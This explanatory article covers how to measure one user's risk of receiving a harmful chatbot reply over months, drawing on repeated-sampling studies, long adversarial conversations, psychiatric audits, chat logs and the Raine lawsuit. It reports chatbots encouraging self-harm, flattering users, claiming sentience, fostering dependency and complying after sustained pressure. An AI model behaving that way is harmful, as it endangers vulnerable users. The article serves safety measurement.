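# Measuring the Risk of Rare Harmful Chatbot Replies to One User over Months of Conversation

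## What does it mean to measure a chatbot's safety per user?

Measuring a chatbot's safety per user means estimating how likely one user is to get at least one harmful reply, such as help with a crime or encouragement of self-harm, in a stated period. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation. Developers test the model for harmful replies before a release, and the result is usually the percentage of test prompts it handled acceptably. This percentage is of little use for judging the risk to someone who talks to the chatbot every day for half a year, because that person receives thousands of replies, each partly a matter of chance.

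### How a model draws a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the whole context, meaning the conversation so far plus any instructions and stored memory, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that ends the reply. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

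p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the favourites, and a higher one gives outsiders more of a chance. As T approaches zero the software simply takes the top-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

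Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and the refusal scores 5 points higher. We calculate that the model would choose the compliant opening 0.67% of the time at T = 1, about 0.0045% at T = 0.5, and 7.6% at T = 2. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so an unlikely opening can lead the model to comply in the rest of the reply. The same model can therefore answer the same question, after the same conversation, safely one time and harmfully another.

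Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) does not remove the risk of harmful replies. The chance of a harmful reply to a given context is then either 0 or 1, and every user who reaches a context where it is 1 gets the harmful reply. Chatbots usually run with some randomness anyway, because it makes their writing more varied.

### The usual safety test

In the standard procedure, a developer assembles a fixed set of prompts, generates one reply to each (sometimes a few), and passes the replies to a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The developer then reports the per-prompt pass rate, which is the share of replies the judge found acceptable.

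Testing a chatbot with one reply per prompt takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and catches a model that fails badly. But Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a test can vary either the prompts or the replies drawn for each prompt, and nearly all the effort has gone into the prompts. To see what one draw per prompt misses, they gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get round a refusal. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. With a single greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 draws per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

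Nobody sends the same request 10,000 times, and a judge that mislabels one reply in several thousand would produce some of those hits by mistake. The models tested are also far weaker than the leading commercial ones. Still, label errors alone can't explain such a wide gap. The gap also weakens the case for using pass rates even just to rank models, because two of the five models swapped places once the number of draws per request passed 1,000.

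Tests also omit the user's history. Test prompts mostly arrive in an empty conversation or after a few scripted turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a psychiatry viewpoint article, notes that newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, which keeps the labelling reliable and the laboratory work manageable, but that harmful spirals in real use often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Fixed prompt sets also become less informative once developers train on them, because a good score may then reflect familiarity with the test.

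Per-user safety also depends on how much a person uses the chatbot, but a model's pass rate is the same whether its user asks for one recipe a week or writes to it all day.

### Harm probability, exposure and per-user risk

Three quantities put these missing pieces back. The *harm probability* belongs to a single context. Write c for the context, x for a reply, p(x | c) for the model's probability of producing that reply, and h(x; c) for the judge's verdict, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. Then, following the definition that Angell and colleagues use under the name "query-risk",

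q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1], with x drawn from p(· | c).

Many different replies may count as harmful, each with a very small probability, and q(c) is the sum of their probabilities.

*Exposure* is the number of replies, n, that a person receives in the period considered. *Per-user risk* is the chance that at least one of those n replies is harmful:

R = P[h(x_t; c_t) = 1 for at least one t from 1 to n].

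The context c has a subscript because every reply and every new message lengthens it, so the harm probability at reply 4,000 may be very different from the one at reply 4. Per-user risk can only rise as exposure grows, and how fast it rises depends on the harm probability at each reply. Medical statisticians call this kind of set-up time-to-event analysis. Morrin proposes using it for chatbots by counting the turns until the first high-risk cue appears. In these terms, per-user risk is the chance that the first harmful reply comes within n replies.

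A value of R is meaningless without a stated judge, period and kind of user. R is the risk of receiving a harmful reply. Whether that reply then injures anybody is a separate question that is much harder to answer.

Per-user risk also differs from the figure that matters most to the company running the service. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which averages one harmful output a day. That is 365 a year (our calculation). Those 365 replies might go to 365 different people, or nearly all of them might go to a dozen people having long, troubled conversations. The company's total and its average over all traffic are the same in both cases, but each of the dozen faces a negligible risk in the first case and a near certainty of harmful replies in the second.

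### The draw, the wording and the person

Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful varies from case to case for several reasons, which have to be measured differently. The simplest is chance, since a chatbot can give different replies in the same context. Sampling more replies with the context held fixed gives a more stable estimate of q(c), the probability of a harmful reply in context c.

Sampling more replies to one phrasing of a request doesn't show how the risk changes with wording. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request, not meant to fool the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Even a very precise estimate for one phrasing may therefore poorly predict the risk when a real person asks for the same thing in their own words.

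A user's earlier messages and stored memories are part of the model's context, so they change which replies it is likely to give. The user's circumstances also change which replies are harmful. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected advice on money and health from three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had evaluators rate its safety on a 7-point scale. For highly vulnerable users, replies scored 5 ("safe") when evaluators didn't know the user's circumstances, but the same replies scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when evaluators did.

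Kempermann and colleagues added the user's situation to the test prompts, using either the details that users said they would disclose or those that professionals considered relevant to safety, but neither version fully closed the gap. The study is exploratory and covers two topics, but it implies fairly directly that for some users the verdict h(x; c), which depends only on the text, should also depend on facts about the person that never appear there. A judge who reads only the transcript will tend to understate the harm probability for the people a harmful reply could hurt most.

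### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in late August (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The following account of his ChatGPT use is the family's allegation.

In its *First Amended Complaint*, Edelson PC, the family's law firm, dates his regular use of ChatGPT to September 2024, when he was asking about geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was writing about anxiety and suicide. The firm alleges that ChatGPT began to discuss suicide methods with him by January 2025, and that over the following months his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300.

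The usual test, with one reply to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, produces 313 replies, roughly as many as the family says he received in a single day that April (our comparison, which takes a "chat" to mean one message and its reply; the complaint doesn't define the word). Those test replies would all have come in new conversations, without anything he had confided over the winter. A tester who sampled his September conversations would have found the chatbot helping with homework. If the allegations are right, the danger lay in contexts that only months of use could have produced, and he was receiving hundreds of replies a day in those contexts.

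OpenAI disputes this account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company wrote that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In its court response, OpenAI denied responsibility, pointed to risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT by years, and said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The referrals and the allegations are compatible, because a model that draws its replies at random can give the same person the right reply a hundred times and still give a terrible one on other draws. The hundred good replies raise the model's pass rate, but per-user risk depends on whether the person ever receives a terrible one.

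The complaint also shows that harmful replies are hard to count, even with one person's full record. According to the passage that Tech Policy Press quoted, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The count therefore varies about sixteenfold with the confidence threshold. A flag for self-harm content also doesn't prove that a reply was harmful, since a message urging someone to call a crisis line is about self-harm too.

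No court has yet decided who is right. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition to coordinate the Raine suit with eleven others against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a coordinating trial judge took over. The cases are now in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated the company's legal responsibility as an open question. The number of suits keeps growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs within a few days in October.

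None of this yields a rate, because no lawsuit supplies the denominator, which is the number of people who used the chatbot as heavily and in a similar state of mind, including those who never received a harmful reply. Lawsuits also reach the public because something went terribly wrong, so a collection of them is far from a random sample of users. The Raine case can show which unit to measure, but neither it nor a dozen coordinated cases can show how large the risk is.

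### Harm without a harmful reply

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that harm comes from a particular reply, which a competent judge could identify. That holds when a chatbot gives information about a suicide method to someone in danger, but not for much of what worries clinicians. Morrin argues that people can deteriorate while the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. They may use it compulsively, sleep badly and withdraw from other people, until the relationship with the chatbot displaces most other things in their lives. Some develop delusions over days or weeks of friendly agreement from the chatbot. On this view, looking only for dangerous outputs misses harm at earlier stages, as an alcohol programme would if it treated only people who were already visibly jaundiced.

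The Raine complaint contains both kinds of allegation. Besides the replies about methods, Edelson PC alleges a long run of warm, validating messages that drew the boy away from his family. The petition that the Superior Court of California granted contains a similar claim across eight cases, in which the plaintiffs blame psychological dependency on stored memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. A judge rating any one of those validating messages alone might well pass it. In the notation above, h(x_t; c_t) could be 0 for every t, so the count of harmful replies would be zero even while the user got steadily worse.

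A judge that reads the whole conversation can recover part of this, because it can count the four-hundredth expression of agreement with a paranoid belief as harmful even if the first was not. Morrin describes a benchmark that moves in this direction, Psychosis-bench, in which a language model scores how far each reply confirms a delusion or enables harm over 12 turns, with each reply building on the earlier ones. The line between the two kinds of harm therefore depends somewhat on how much the judge reads.

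Two people can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind, and a transcript doesn't record whether someone slept. Morrin therefore wants researchers to study the users as well, by asking them after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue it, and by linking transcripts that patients agree to donate with their health records. The case for this research rests on clinical reports and publicised tragedies, and doesn't include an estimate of how common slow harm is. If researchers calculate per-user risk by counting bad replies, they leave out that harm, and how much they leave out is unknown.

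## How much does the chance of a harmful reply vary between draws, wordings and stages of a conversation?

When a judge can recognise a harmful reply, researchers can measure how its probability changes between contexts. In small open models, rewording a request can raise the probability of a harmful reply more than a thousandfold. When a simulated user kept pressing the same request, models that almost always refused at first gave unsafe replies more than half the time about fifty replies later. Most of this evidence comes from open models and from simulated users told to get a harmful reply, so it supports the general pattern much better than any particular rate for a commercial chatbot.

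### Many draws from one context

Angell and colleagues found rare harmful replies in all five of the open models that they sampled 10,000 times per request, but far more in some than in others:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
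| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are the two models whose ranking reversed. A developer who compared them on a handful of replies would pick Llama, which does worse than Qwen over many replies.

Labelling mistakes can substantially inflate these counts. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" reply even for a model that never gave one (our calculation). But the judge flagged a reply for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo, so its false alarm rate on Olmo's replies can't have exceeded about 2 in 100,000, assuming false alarms fell evenly across requests. The same rate would explain flags on 18% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, far fewer than the 74% observed. The judge may mislabel one model's style of refusal more often than another's, though, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

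Judge errors matter more when many replies are drawn, especially if the judge is crude. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, an older open model. In the baseline test, neither a keyword check nor a language-model judge counted any failures. After 100 draws per request, the keyword check counted at least one failure on 100% of the requests and the language-model judge on 50%. The keyword check treats any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, and some of the 100 replies were incoherent or off the subject. Nguyen and colleagues note that selecting among many replies can amplify a judge's false positives. Nobody had validated their language-model judge against human labels either, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 0 to 50%.

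For some requests, the outcome changes within a few draws. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote 20 replies per request, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 replies received more than one label for 18% to 28% of requests. Labels varied more at higher temperatures. With Llama 3.1 8B, the five seeds produced more than one label for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found harmful replies at every temperature tested and concluded that three or fewer samples per prompt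 can't establish that a model won't fail.

At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B wrote five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%, although greedy decoding should in theory give the same reply every time. Larsen suspects that the variation comes from small rounding differences in how graphics chips process requests in batches. The harm probability of a context therefore needn't be exactly 0 or 1 on real hardware, even with greedy decoding. The judge also gave different labels to some identical texts, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature 0.

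Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged these two labels, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The self-harm result is mildly reassuring, but 20 draws are too few to find rare failures. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, all 20 would be acceptable 82% of the time (our calculation).

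For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated that a single draw misclassifies about 7.5% of requests (7.6% in the paper's discussion), meaning that its label differs from the most common one among the 20 replies. Three draws raise agreement with the most common label to 95%, and Larsen recommends at least that many. However, the most common label is the wrong target for measuring per-user risk. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, a test that reports "refusal" is correct by this standard, but someone who sends the request has a 15% chance of getting what they asked for.

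### From one prompt to the next

A test with a few draws per prompt can measure a model's average failure rate accurately and still miss half or more of the prompts on which the model sometimes fails. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark through two small open models, drawing five replies per prompt and then 150 in a separate run. The average failure rate of Qwen 2.5 7B was 7.50% with five draws and 7.54% with 150, and that of Gemma 3n E4B was 0.63% both times. But the number of prompts with at least one observed failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma.

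The failures are also spread unevenly across prompts, which the averages don't show. All of Gemma's failures in the run with 150 draws per prompt came from those 290 prompts, about 5% of the set, and it failed on them roughly 12% of the time (our calculation). Someone whose conversations keep returning to one of those prompts faces a risk nearly twenty times the average, and most other people face almost none.

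Drawing 150 replies to every prompt takes thirty times as much computation as drawing five, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts with no failures in the five-draw run were worth testing further. They trained a statistical model on the five-draw results, using the wording and meaning of each prompt, and ranked the prompts that had not failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the failures later found in the longer run for Qwen and 18.7% of those for Gemma, compared with about 10% expected in a random tenth. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well.

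This is a useful way to spend a limited budget, but around three-quarters or more of the hidden failures lay outside the top tenth, so a low rank does not guarantee safety. The labels are also unreliable. The automated judge agreed with one of the researchers on only 80% of 200 replies, and a single wrong label in 150 is enough to count a prompt as a failure, so some of the "hidden failures" are probably labelling mistakes.

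### From one wording to another

Resemblance is only a rough guide, because two requests with the same meaning can have very different harm probabilities. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 of their 313 requests. It refused to rephrase the other four, which concerned biosecurity. They estimated the harm probability of each version with importance sampling, which samples from an altered, less safe model and corrects for the alteration.

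One of the requests asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. The chance rose from about one in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Since these are the worst of 25, they show how far the probability can move, and typical rewrites move it less. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues checked the estimates by drawing replies directly from the target models with the worst-scoring rewrites. Harmful replies did appear after fewer draws, at rates in line with the estimates.

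For a user who returns to a subject over several months, the worst wording may matter more than the typical one. Suppose 24 wordings of a request each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply, and a 25th has a 19% chance. Someone who picks a wording at random has a 0.76% chance of getting a harmful reply (our calculation), and almost all of that risk comes from the 25th wording. A tester who tried only a few wordings would probably miss that one and report a risk thousands of times too low.

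### As the conversation goes on

In real use, a request comes after other messages, and repeated pressure can make models comply. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested this with three open models and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who persisted after refusals, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

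They measured conversation length as "depth", which counts the messages of both sides, so their depth 101 is the model's 51st reply and depth 11 is its sixth. Up to the sixth reply they built a complete tree of possible conversations: the model wrote two alternative replies at each point, the simulated user answered each in two ways, and so on. Beyond that the tree grows too fast, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request. The shares of safe replies at the first, sixth and 51st reply were:

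| Model | Medical request | Weapons request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

More than half of the total drop came within the first six replies, which is about as far as most multi-turn tests go. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so by the 51st reply the model had often already produced unsafe replies, which were still in its context. The figures for the 51st reply are therefore a poor measure of how likely a still-safe conversation is to go wrong at that point, but they do give a lower limit for the risk over the whole conversation. If 85% of Gemma's 51st replies to the medical request were unsafe, at least 85% of those conversations contained an unsafe reply.

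Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone causes the decline, because repetition, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all increase as a conversation gets longer. They noticed that the simulated user's messages tended to become milder, by the classifier's labels, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the replies depend on the history as well as the latest message, although a message labelled mild, such as "go on", can still refer to a weapon. They used a single automated judge, whose ratings may be affected by a transcript full of hostile messages. They also tested only two requests. The study shows that such a decline can happen but, as they say, doesn't estimate how common it is.

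An audit of how chatbots treat people with psychiatric problems provides more direct evidence that one bad reply leads to others. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta in 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually played the user, who had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or a risky plan approved. Another model scored each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

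Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with the simulated users who had mania or psychosis. To test whether earlier replies contributed to the rise, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more with a calmer version, then compared how the conversation continued after each version. Over the next five turns, the chatbot scored about 0.4 points lower on average after the calmer version, with no clear sign that the effect was wearing off. The difference is small on a ten-point scale, but it shows that a concerning reply can make the ones after it worse.

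The rise is hard to convert into a probability of harm per turn because the simulated user could end the conversation once the chatbot had failed. By design, then, many conversations stop at a high score and the safest run longest. People also find such replies hard to judge, as 27 clinicians agreed only moderately with the automated judge (a correlation of 0.49) and slightly less with one another (0.41).

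Some conversations stayed at a low score throughout, and in others the score rose and then fell again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 as the model under test, about the lowest possible score, so its scores had hardly risen. Because Anthropic models also played the user and the judge in that test, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated it with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5 then scored 1.9, still lower than any other model in the original audit.

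### Developers' own figures for long conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates, in a passage about suicide and self-harm, that the company's latest models are over 95% reliable in long conversations. That sounds far better than anything Salmani and Lewis found. OpenAI tested the models on conversations based on real situations, selected because a model was more likely to fail in them. Error rates on such a set should be higher than in ordinary traffic, as OpenAI says of its evaluations generally.

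Still, the figure is hard to use because OpenAI doesn't say how long the conversations were, how many there were, or whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. The difference between replies and conversations is large for a person who has many such conversations. If the unit is a single reply, "over 95%" means that up to one reply in twenty could fail.

The test conversations may also contain bad replies that the tested model didn't write. In its system card for GPT-5.1 (the safety test report published with the model), OpenAI describes its pre-release tests in this area as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behaviour from earlier models. These tests measure whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, but per-user risk also depends on how often the model would make a conversation go wrong by itself,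 which they don't measure.

More recent figures are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives only improvements. In long conversations, safe-response performance rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Where the warning signs were spread over several separate conversations, it rose by 39% and 52% respectively for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe replies grew by half, that share was at most 67% before the update, since it would otherwise now exceed 100% (our calculation). If it means that unsafe replies fell by half, the earlier share could have been anything. The May 2026 test was probably harder than the one behind the 95% figure, so the two results can't be used to show a trend. Neither can be compared with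 the results for open models, because the conversations, the judges and the definitions of a safe reply all differ.

### Logs from people who were harmed

Simulated conversations may not go wrong in the same way as real ones. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Relatives provided some of these histories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, which is no longer ChatGPT's default model. A language model labelled every message for 28 behaviours.

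More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, under a broad definition that includes approvingly restating what the user just said. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. People in the study expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven. Both kinds of reply appear in the same small set of logs. This is consistent with safe and unsafe replies being draws from one distribution, but differences between users and contexts could produce the same mixture.

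Like the lawsuits, the logs don't come from a known total number of users, so none of these percentages is a rate for chatbot users in general. The participants came through a survey, a support group for people who had suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists who had reported on their cases. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Even the 9.9% describes how chatbots answered people who were harmed. People who got better answers and weren't harmed had no reason to volunteer.

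A selected sample can still show which kinds of messages tend to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. If that link is causal, the chatbot's replies partly determine how long a conversation lasts, and the people who get the most troubling replies also go on to receive the most replies. The number of replies and the chance that each is harmful would then rise together, so multiplying their averages would understate the risk to the worst-affected users.

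The labels also need some care, because two of the researchers checked the 133 user messages that the language model had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They also warn that agreement between the model and human readers varied widely across behaviours.

### Do the results carry over to current products and ordinary users?

None of the repeated-draw studies above tested a current commercial model. Angell and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Larsen names larger models as an open question. There is reason to expect lower rates from the leading products, because newer models in the psychiatric audit scored better than older ones from the same developer, except in xAI's Grok family, and all nine models it tested have since had successors.

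But newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic had earlier found some regressions in how Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the claude.ai system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation.

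Researchers usually test a model through a developer interface, without the product's system prompt, so they may overstate the risk in the finished product. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Other product features, above all stored memory, could raise the risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their audit did not cover the products' system prompts or memory. Results for bare models could therefore overstate or understate the risk in the products, and the direction of the error may differ between a new user and one with six months of stored history.

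Hostile users are a bigger obstacle to applying these figures to ordinary conversations. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user pursued one harmful goal for fifty messages, which few people do, so the fall from nearly 100% to under 50% safe replies shouldn't be read as a forecast for someone who chats about work and recipes for as long. In the psychiatric audit, simulated users with no psychiatric vulnerability received significantly less concerning replies than vulnerable users with the same six aims, so length alone is evidently not enough to produce the worst scores.

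The risk to real people could be higher or lower than in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, so their term "risk floor" seems too strong. They use it because 30 simulated profiles can't cover every way that mental illness shows itself. But they also told their simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a failure while staying in character, and a real person with the same illness usually has no such aim. Real people may also talk for much longer than ten turns, which could raise their risk.

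Harmful replies can also occur when the user isn't hostile. The rewrites that sharply raised the probability of harm were ordinary paraphrases, although the requests themselves were harmful. The 19 people in the chat logs weren't testing safeguards, and many were fond of the chatbot. A friendly conversation can lead a vulnerable user into contexts where bad replies are more likely, and only measurements on long conversations of that kind could show how much more likely. Simulations that run for 30 days are one attempt to get such measurements.

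## How does a small risk per reply add up for one user over months?

If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, someone who receives 50 replies a day for six months has about a 9% chance of getting at least one. That figure holds only if every reply carries the same risk, independent of the others. In real conversations, the risk changes with the context and harmful replies tend to cluster, so the same average rate can mean one harmful reply each for many users or a long series of them for a few.

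### Equal risk at every reply

Suppose every reply has the same harm probability p, and one harmful reply makes the next neither more nor less likely. A single reply is acceptable with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n replies are acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n, and per-user risk is the remainder:

R = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, R is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the average number of harmful replies per user. A user who receives 50 replies a day for 180 days receives 9,000 in total, so n = 9,000. If p is 10⁻⁵, np is 0.09 and R is 8.6%. If p is 10⁻⁴, np is 0.9 and R is 59%.

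The product np is the average number of harmful replies, and it is close to the probability of at least one only when it is small. Angell and colleagues treat the two as roughly equal in a footnote to their example of a service that averages one harmful output a day. At that average, the chance of at least one on a given day is only 63%, so more than a third of days would have none (our calculation).

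Fifty replies a day is heavy use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is 25.7 messages per user per week, or fewer than four a day. But the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 20,600 messages each, counting both sides, so each received roughly 10,000 replies. The Raine family alleges more than 300 chats a day in April 2025. At that rate, a user would receive more than 9,000 replies in a month.

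We calculate the following risks over 180 days for an average and a heavy user:

| Harm probability per reply | Average user (about 660 replies) | Heavy user (9,000 replies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% | 99.99% |

To keep the heavy user's risk below 1%, the harm probability would have to be no more than about 1.1 in a million.

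According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so their exposure also tends to grow. Someone who began at 50 a day and rose steadily to 75 would receive 11,250 replies in 180 days. At one harmful reply in 100,000, their risk of receiving at least one would be 10.6%, compared with 8.6% if they had stayed at 50 a day (our calculation).

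### When the risk depends on what came before

Harm probability can rise steeply as a conversation goes on, so a single p is rarely realistic. The formula for changing risk is

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p_t is the chance that reply t is harmful, given that none of the earlier ones was. The formula doesn't require independent replies, because each factor already takes the earlier ones into account. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses this chain of conditional probabilities to show that if p_t never drops below some minimum, however small, the chance of a conversation without an unsafe reply keeps shrinking.

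A short stretch of riskier replies can account for most of a user's total risk. Suppose each of a user's first 8,000 replies has a one in 10 million chance of being harmful, and each of the last 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The user's chance of receiving at least one harmful reply is then 9.6%, and more than 99% of that risk comes from the last 1,000 replies. A tester who measured only the early replies and assumed all 9,000 were equally risky would report 0.09% (our calculations).

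The formula can't use Salmani and Lewis's failure rates at the 51st reply. They don't fit the definition of p_t, because many of those conversations had already gone wrong. Such rates can be used in the union bound, a cruder limit that *TRACE* also uses. Under this bound, R can't exceed the sum of the plain failure rates at each reply, however the replies depend on one another. The bound is useful when harm is rare. If the plain rates average less than 1.1 in a million over 9,000 replies, R must be below 1%. But if half of all replies are unsafe, the sum reaches 100% after two replies and the bound no longer limits R.

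Another approach is to find a minimum probability of safety that holds at every turn and raise it to the power of the number of turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) shows that the resulting guarantee shrinks exponentially and offers little practical assurance beyond a few turns. A guarantee of 99.9% per turn falls to 37% after 1,000 turns and to about 0.01% after 9,000 (our calculation). By then the worst-case guarantee no longer rules anything out, though this doesn't mean the user will almost certainly come to harm.

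### The same average, spread over different users

Harm probability also differs between users, and the average over all replies conceals this. Suppose 1% of users face a harm probability of 10⁻³ and the rest face none. The average is still 10⁻⁵. For 100,000 users who each receive 9,000 replies, we calculate:

| | Everyone faces 10⁻⁵ | 1% face 10⁻³, the rest none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies in total | 9,000 | 9,000 |
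| Users who receive at least one | about 8,600 | about 1,000 |
| Harmful replies per affected user | 1.05 | 9 |
| Users who receive three or more | about 11 | about 990 |

A developer who knew only the average rate and put it into the equal-risk formula would report a risk of 8.6% for every user. That is too high for 99% of users and far too low for the other 1%, nearly all of whom receive harmful replies. The formula also overstates the share of users affected whenever users differ in risk, because further harmful replies to someone who has already had one raise the average rate without adding to the number of people affected.

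The error reverses if the injury takes several bad replies, as it might when a chatbot gradually reinforces a delusion. Assuming equal, independent risk would then understate the number of people who receive three or more bad replies by a factor of nearly ninety. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI agent completes a dangerous task in several steps. If each of two steps succeeds with probability r, but a single hidden cause decides both, the agent completes the task with probability r, whereas assuming independence would give r². If r is 1%, the true risk is a hundred times the calculated one.

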